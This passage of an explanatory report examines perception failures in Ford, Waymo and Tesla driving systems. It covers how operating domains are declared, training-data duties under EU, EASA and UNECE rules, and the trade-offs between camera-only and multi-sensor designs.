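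Darkness may have contributed to the crashes. Ford told the investigators that it would not expect current systems to be confident enough to brake for a stationary vehicle at high speed at night. But the crashes combined darkness, high speed and a stationary vehicle, and there is no matching daytime run to isolate the effect of darkness. They therefore aren't clear evidence of an observation shift, let alone of missing night images in the training data.

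The published safety tests did not cover this combination either. When Ford built these cars, American tests of emergency braking for a stopped vehicle went up to 25 mph, and European tests went up to about 50 mph. From September 2029, a new federal standard will require most new cars to avoid a stopped vehicle at up to 62 mph, including at night, and to brake at speeds up to 90 mph.

The NTSB named the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause of both crashes. The driver in the first crash, in San Antonio, looked at the road for about one of the last five seconds before impact. The Philadelphia driver had been drinking, was probably using a phone, and was driving 27 mph above the limit. A supervised system relies on the driver as its fallback, and in these crashes both the sensors and the driver failed.

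### Waymo and a flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio (The Next Web, 2026) reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but kept going. Waymo recalled all 3,791 vehicles with the same software.

Here the car detected the unusual condition but responded wrongly, and the recall report does not give a cause. The software may have underestimated the depth of the water, which would be a perception error, or it may have estimated the depth correctly and still directed the car to continue. More pictures of floods might help in the first case but probably not in the second.

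The cause is equally unclear in a second Waymo recall, for cars that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to the cars giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone", and only the second explanation involves the sensors.

### Declaring and checking an operating domain

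Ford's declared operating domain for hands-free BlueCruise is limited to "Blue Zones", which are mapped highways that have entry and exit ramps and meet limits on lane width and curvature. The car uses satellite positioning to check its location, one camera to check for lane markings on both sides, and another to check that the driver is looking ahead. If the driver accelerates above 80 mph, the system switches to a mode that requires hands on the wheel.

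The car can measure all of these things easily, but they are a poor guide to whether its sensors can detect what is ahead. The operating domain included darkness, construction zones where the lanes stayed open and wide enough, and speeds between 65 and 80 mph, at which cruise control ignores stationary vehicles by design. Both fatal crashes therefore happened inside the domain. If Ford had derived the domain from the perception errors that the control loop can tolerate, as Hsieh and colleagues proposed for lane keeping, it would probably have set a lower speed limit, at least at night. The NTSB similarly recommended federal guidelines that set maximum speeds according to a system's overall capabilities.

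Waymo's cars have no driver to take over at the limits of their operating domain, so the company tries to keep them away from those limits. On the day of the flood, it narrowed what it calls the "approved scope of operation", using weather-related controls and changes to its maps. Its cars now avoid faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This was the interim remedy for the recall while Waymo worked on a permanent one. It depends on knowing where and when floods are likely, rather than on the car's ability to judge the depth of water, and it keeps cars off some roads that turn out to be dry.

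Tesla has publicly described a much wider domain. Elon Musk, its chief executive, wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions", and the company posted that FSD can drive in whiteouts. NHTSA quoted both statements and asked Tesla whether they are accurate. It also asked which conditions make FSD hand control back to the driver, how long this takes, and which conditions FSD can't recognise. If a manufacturer excludes almost no conditions in advance, the car has to detect the limits of its domain while driving, and the driver's safety in fog depends on the degradation detector.

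The public often can't find out whether a crash happened inside the system's operating domain. OhMyGeek!'s *Tesla confirma que Autopilot estaba activado en dos choques fatales* (2026) describes three fatal crashes between October 2025 and May 2026 in which Tesla confirmed that driver assistance was on. In the federal records, Tesla withheld the account of each crash, the software version, and whether the road was inside the approved operating area. Two of the cars had stopped on a highway before other vehicles hit them from behind. The software may have braked for something that wasn't there, or the drivers may have fallen asleep or become ill. Hill and Parkinson's *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (2026) also raises the problem of redacted records.

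### Legal duties on training data

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a general legal requirement that a system's data cover its conditions of use. Article 10 requires the data for a high-risk system to be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and suited to its purpose, and to take account of the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which people will use it. A change of setting can change a camera system's feature map, so data from dry Spanish motorways would be hard to defend for a system sold in northern Sweden.

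The duty doesn't apply yet because an amending law of July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* identifies the law as Regulation 2026/1744. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products listed in section A of the Act's first annex.

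Cars are in section B, along with aircraft, and Article 10 does not apply to them directly on either date. Instead, the European Commission has to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes certain new rules under the existing vehicle and aviation laws. A carmaker's duty to use representative data will depend on how the Commission writes those requirements into the vehicle rules.

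Non-binding 2024 guidance on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more specific about coverage. It separates two requirements. Data are complete if they cover the whole operating domain, and representative if conditions occur in them about as often as in use. The two can conflict. If 2 per cent of landings face a low sun, a random sample of 1,000 landings is representative but has only about 20 examples of glare, spread over many sun angles and levels of ambient light. Adding hundreds more such landings would improve coverage but make glare far too common in the data. One solution is to train on the enriched data and estimate the failure rate on a separate sample with realistic proportions.

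A UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. Manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists the main duties: a safety management system, tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, a documented safety case, and monitoring after release. These duties focus on the finished system, and none specifically regulates training data, although a manufacturer could use data coverage as part of its safety case.

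This approach has the advantage that a well-chosen test in fog reveals more about safety in fog than a count of foggy training images does. But someone still has to choose the test conditions, and a condition missing from both the training data and the tests will go unnoticed until the monitoring stage. The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, cautions in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that the rules are a beginning and not a "definitive validation" of the technology. The rules also don't cover supervised systems such as FSD and BlueCruise.

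### Cameras alone or several sensors

A second sensor helps most if it fails in different conditions from the first. Fog that hides a stopped car from a camera barely affects radar, and a guardrail that creates a ghost car on radar doesn't create one on camera. If each sensor independently misses one stopped car in ten in light fog, a car that brakes when either sensor detects something misses only one in a hundred.

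However, that car also brakes for every false alarm from either sensor. If each sensor gives a false alarm at 1 in 1,000 overpasses, the car brakes at about 2 in 1,000. Requiring both sensors to agree cuts this to 1 in a million, but the car then misses 19 per cent of stopped cars, almost twice as many as with one sensor. In fog so thick that the camera detects nothing, the car misses every stopped car, however good the radar is.

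Conflicts of this kind are one of the main arguments for using cameras alone. When camera and radar disagree, the software has to choose between them, and it can choose wrongly. The Philadelphia crash somewhat supports this argument, because the radar probably detected the stopped car and the combined system still didn't brake. But a system can weight its sensors differently in different conditions. If it detects fog, it can rely more on radar, just as the prosthetic arm used its accelerometer to choose among muscle-signal classifiers. This requires reliable fog detection, which Tesla's system appears to have lacked in the crashes under investigation.

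Another argument for relying on vision is that people drive with their eyes. This shows that vision can be enough when visibility is good. It is less convincing in fog, where people also crash and careful drivers slow down because they know they can't see far.

A simpler objection to extra sensors is their cost, and they also need calibration and cleaning. Tesla's own argument rests on the amount of data its cars collect. It has stated that its fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes (about 200 million miles a day), and that FSD can therefore react safely to any scenario, "no matter how rare". The point about mileage has some force, because in the robot experiments, spreading demonstrations over more places helped more than adding demonstrations in the same places, and a fleet of millions of cars encounters far more roads, seasons and kinds of weather than any test programme.

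More images don't help if fog or glare makes a road with a stopped car look the same as an empty one. If the images still contain some information about the car, they also need labels. Later images can often supply these, since a car that is invisible at 80 metres may be clear at 30, and software can then work out where it was in the earlier images. But the company first has to find the relevant recordings, and Tesla had trouble identifying even its crashes.

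Tesla's Elon Musk has reportedly conceded that relying on cameras alone has limits. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of Electrek's reporting, says Musk wrote privately that high-resolution radar with vision would be better than vision alone, but that no good enough radar was available. The same article says such radars are now common. Dagens PS's *Teslas robottaxi under lupp* reports that he also acknowledged that small animals on dark roads are difficult to detect with cameras. He was responding to cases in which Waymo's cars, which have lidar and radar as well as cameras, had hit pets.

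The crashes described here don't allow a fair comparison of sensors, because the companies' cars also differ in software, roads and supervision. A better test would run the same car through the same fog with its radar on and then off. Tesla may have relevant results. In reply to an earlier request, it gave NHTSA an internal document entitled "Radar Saves Us", and the agency has now demanded the test records on which it was based.
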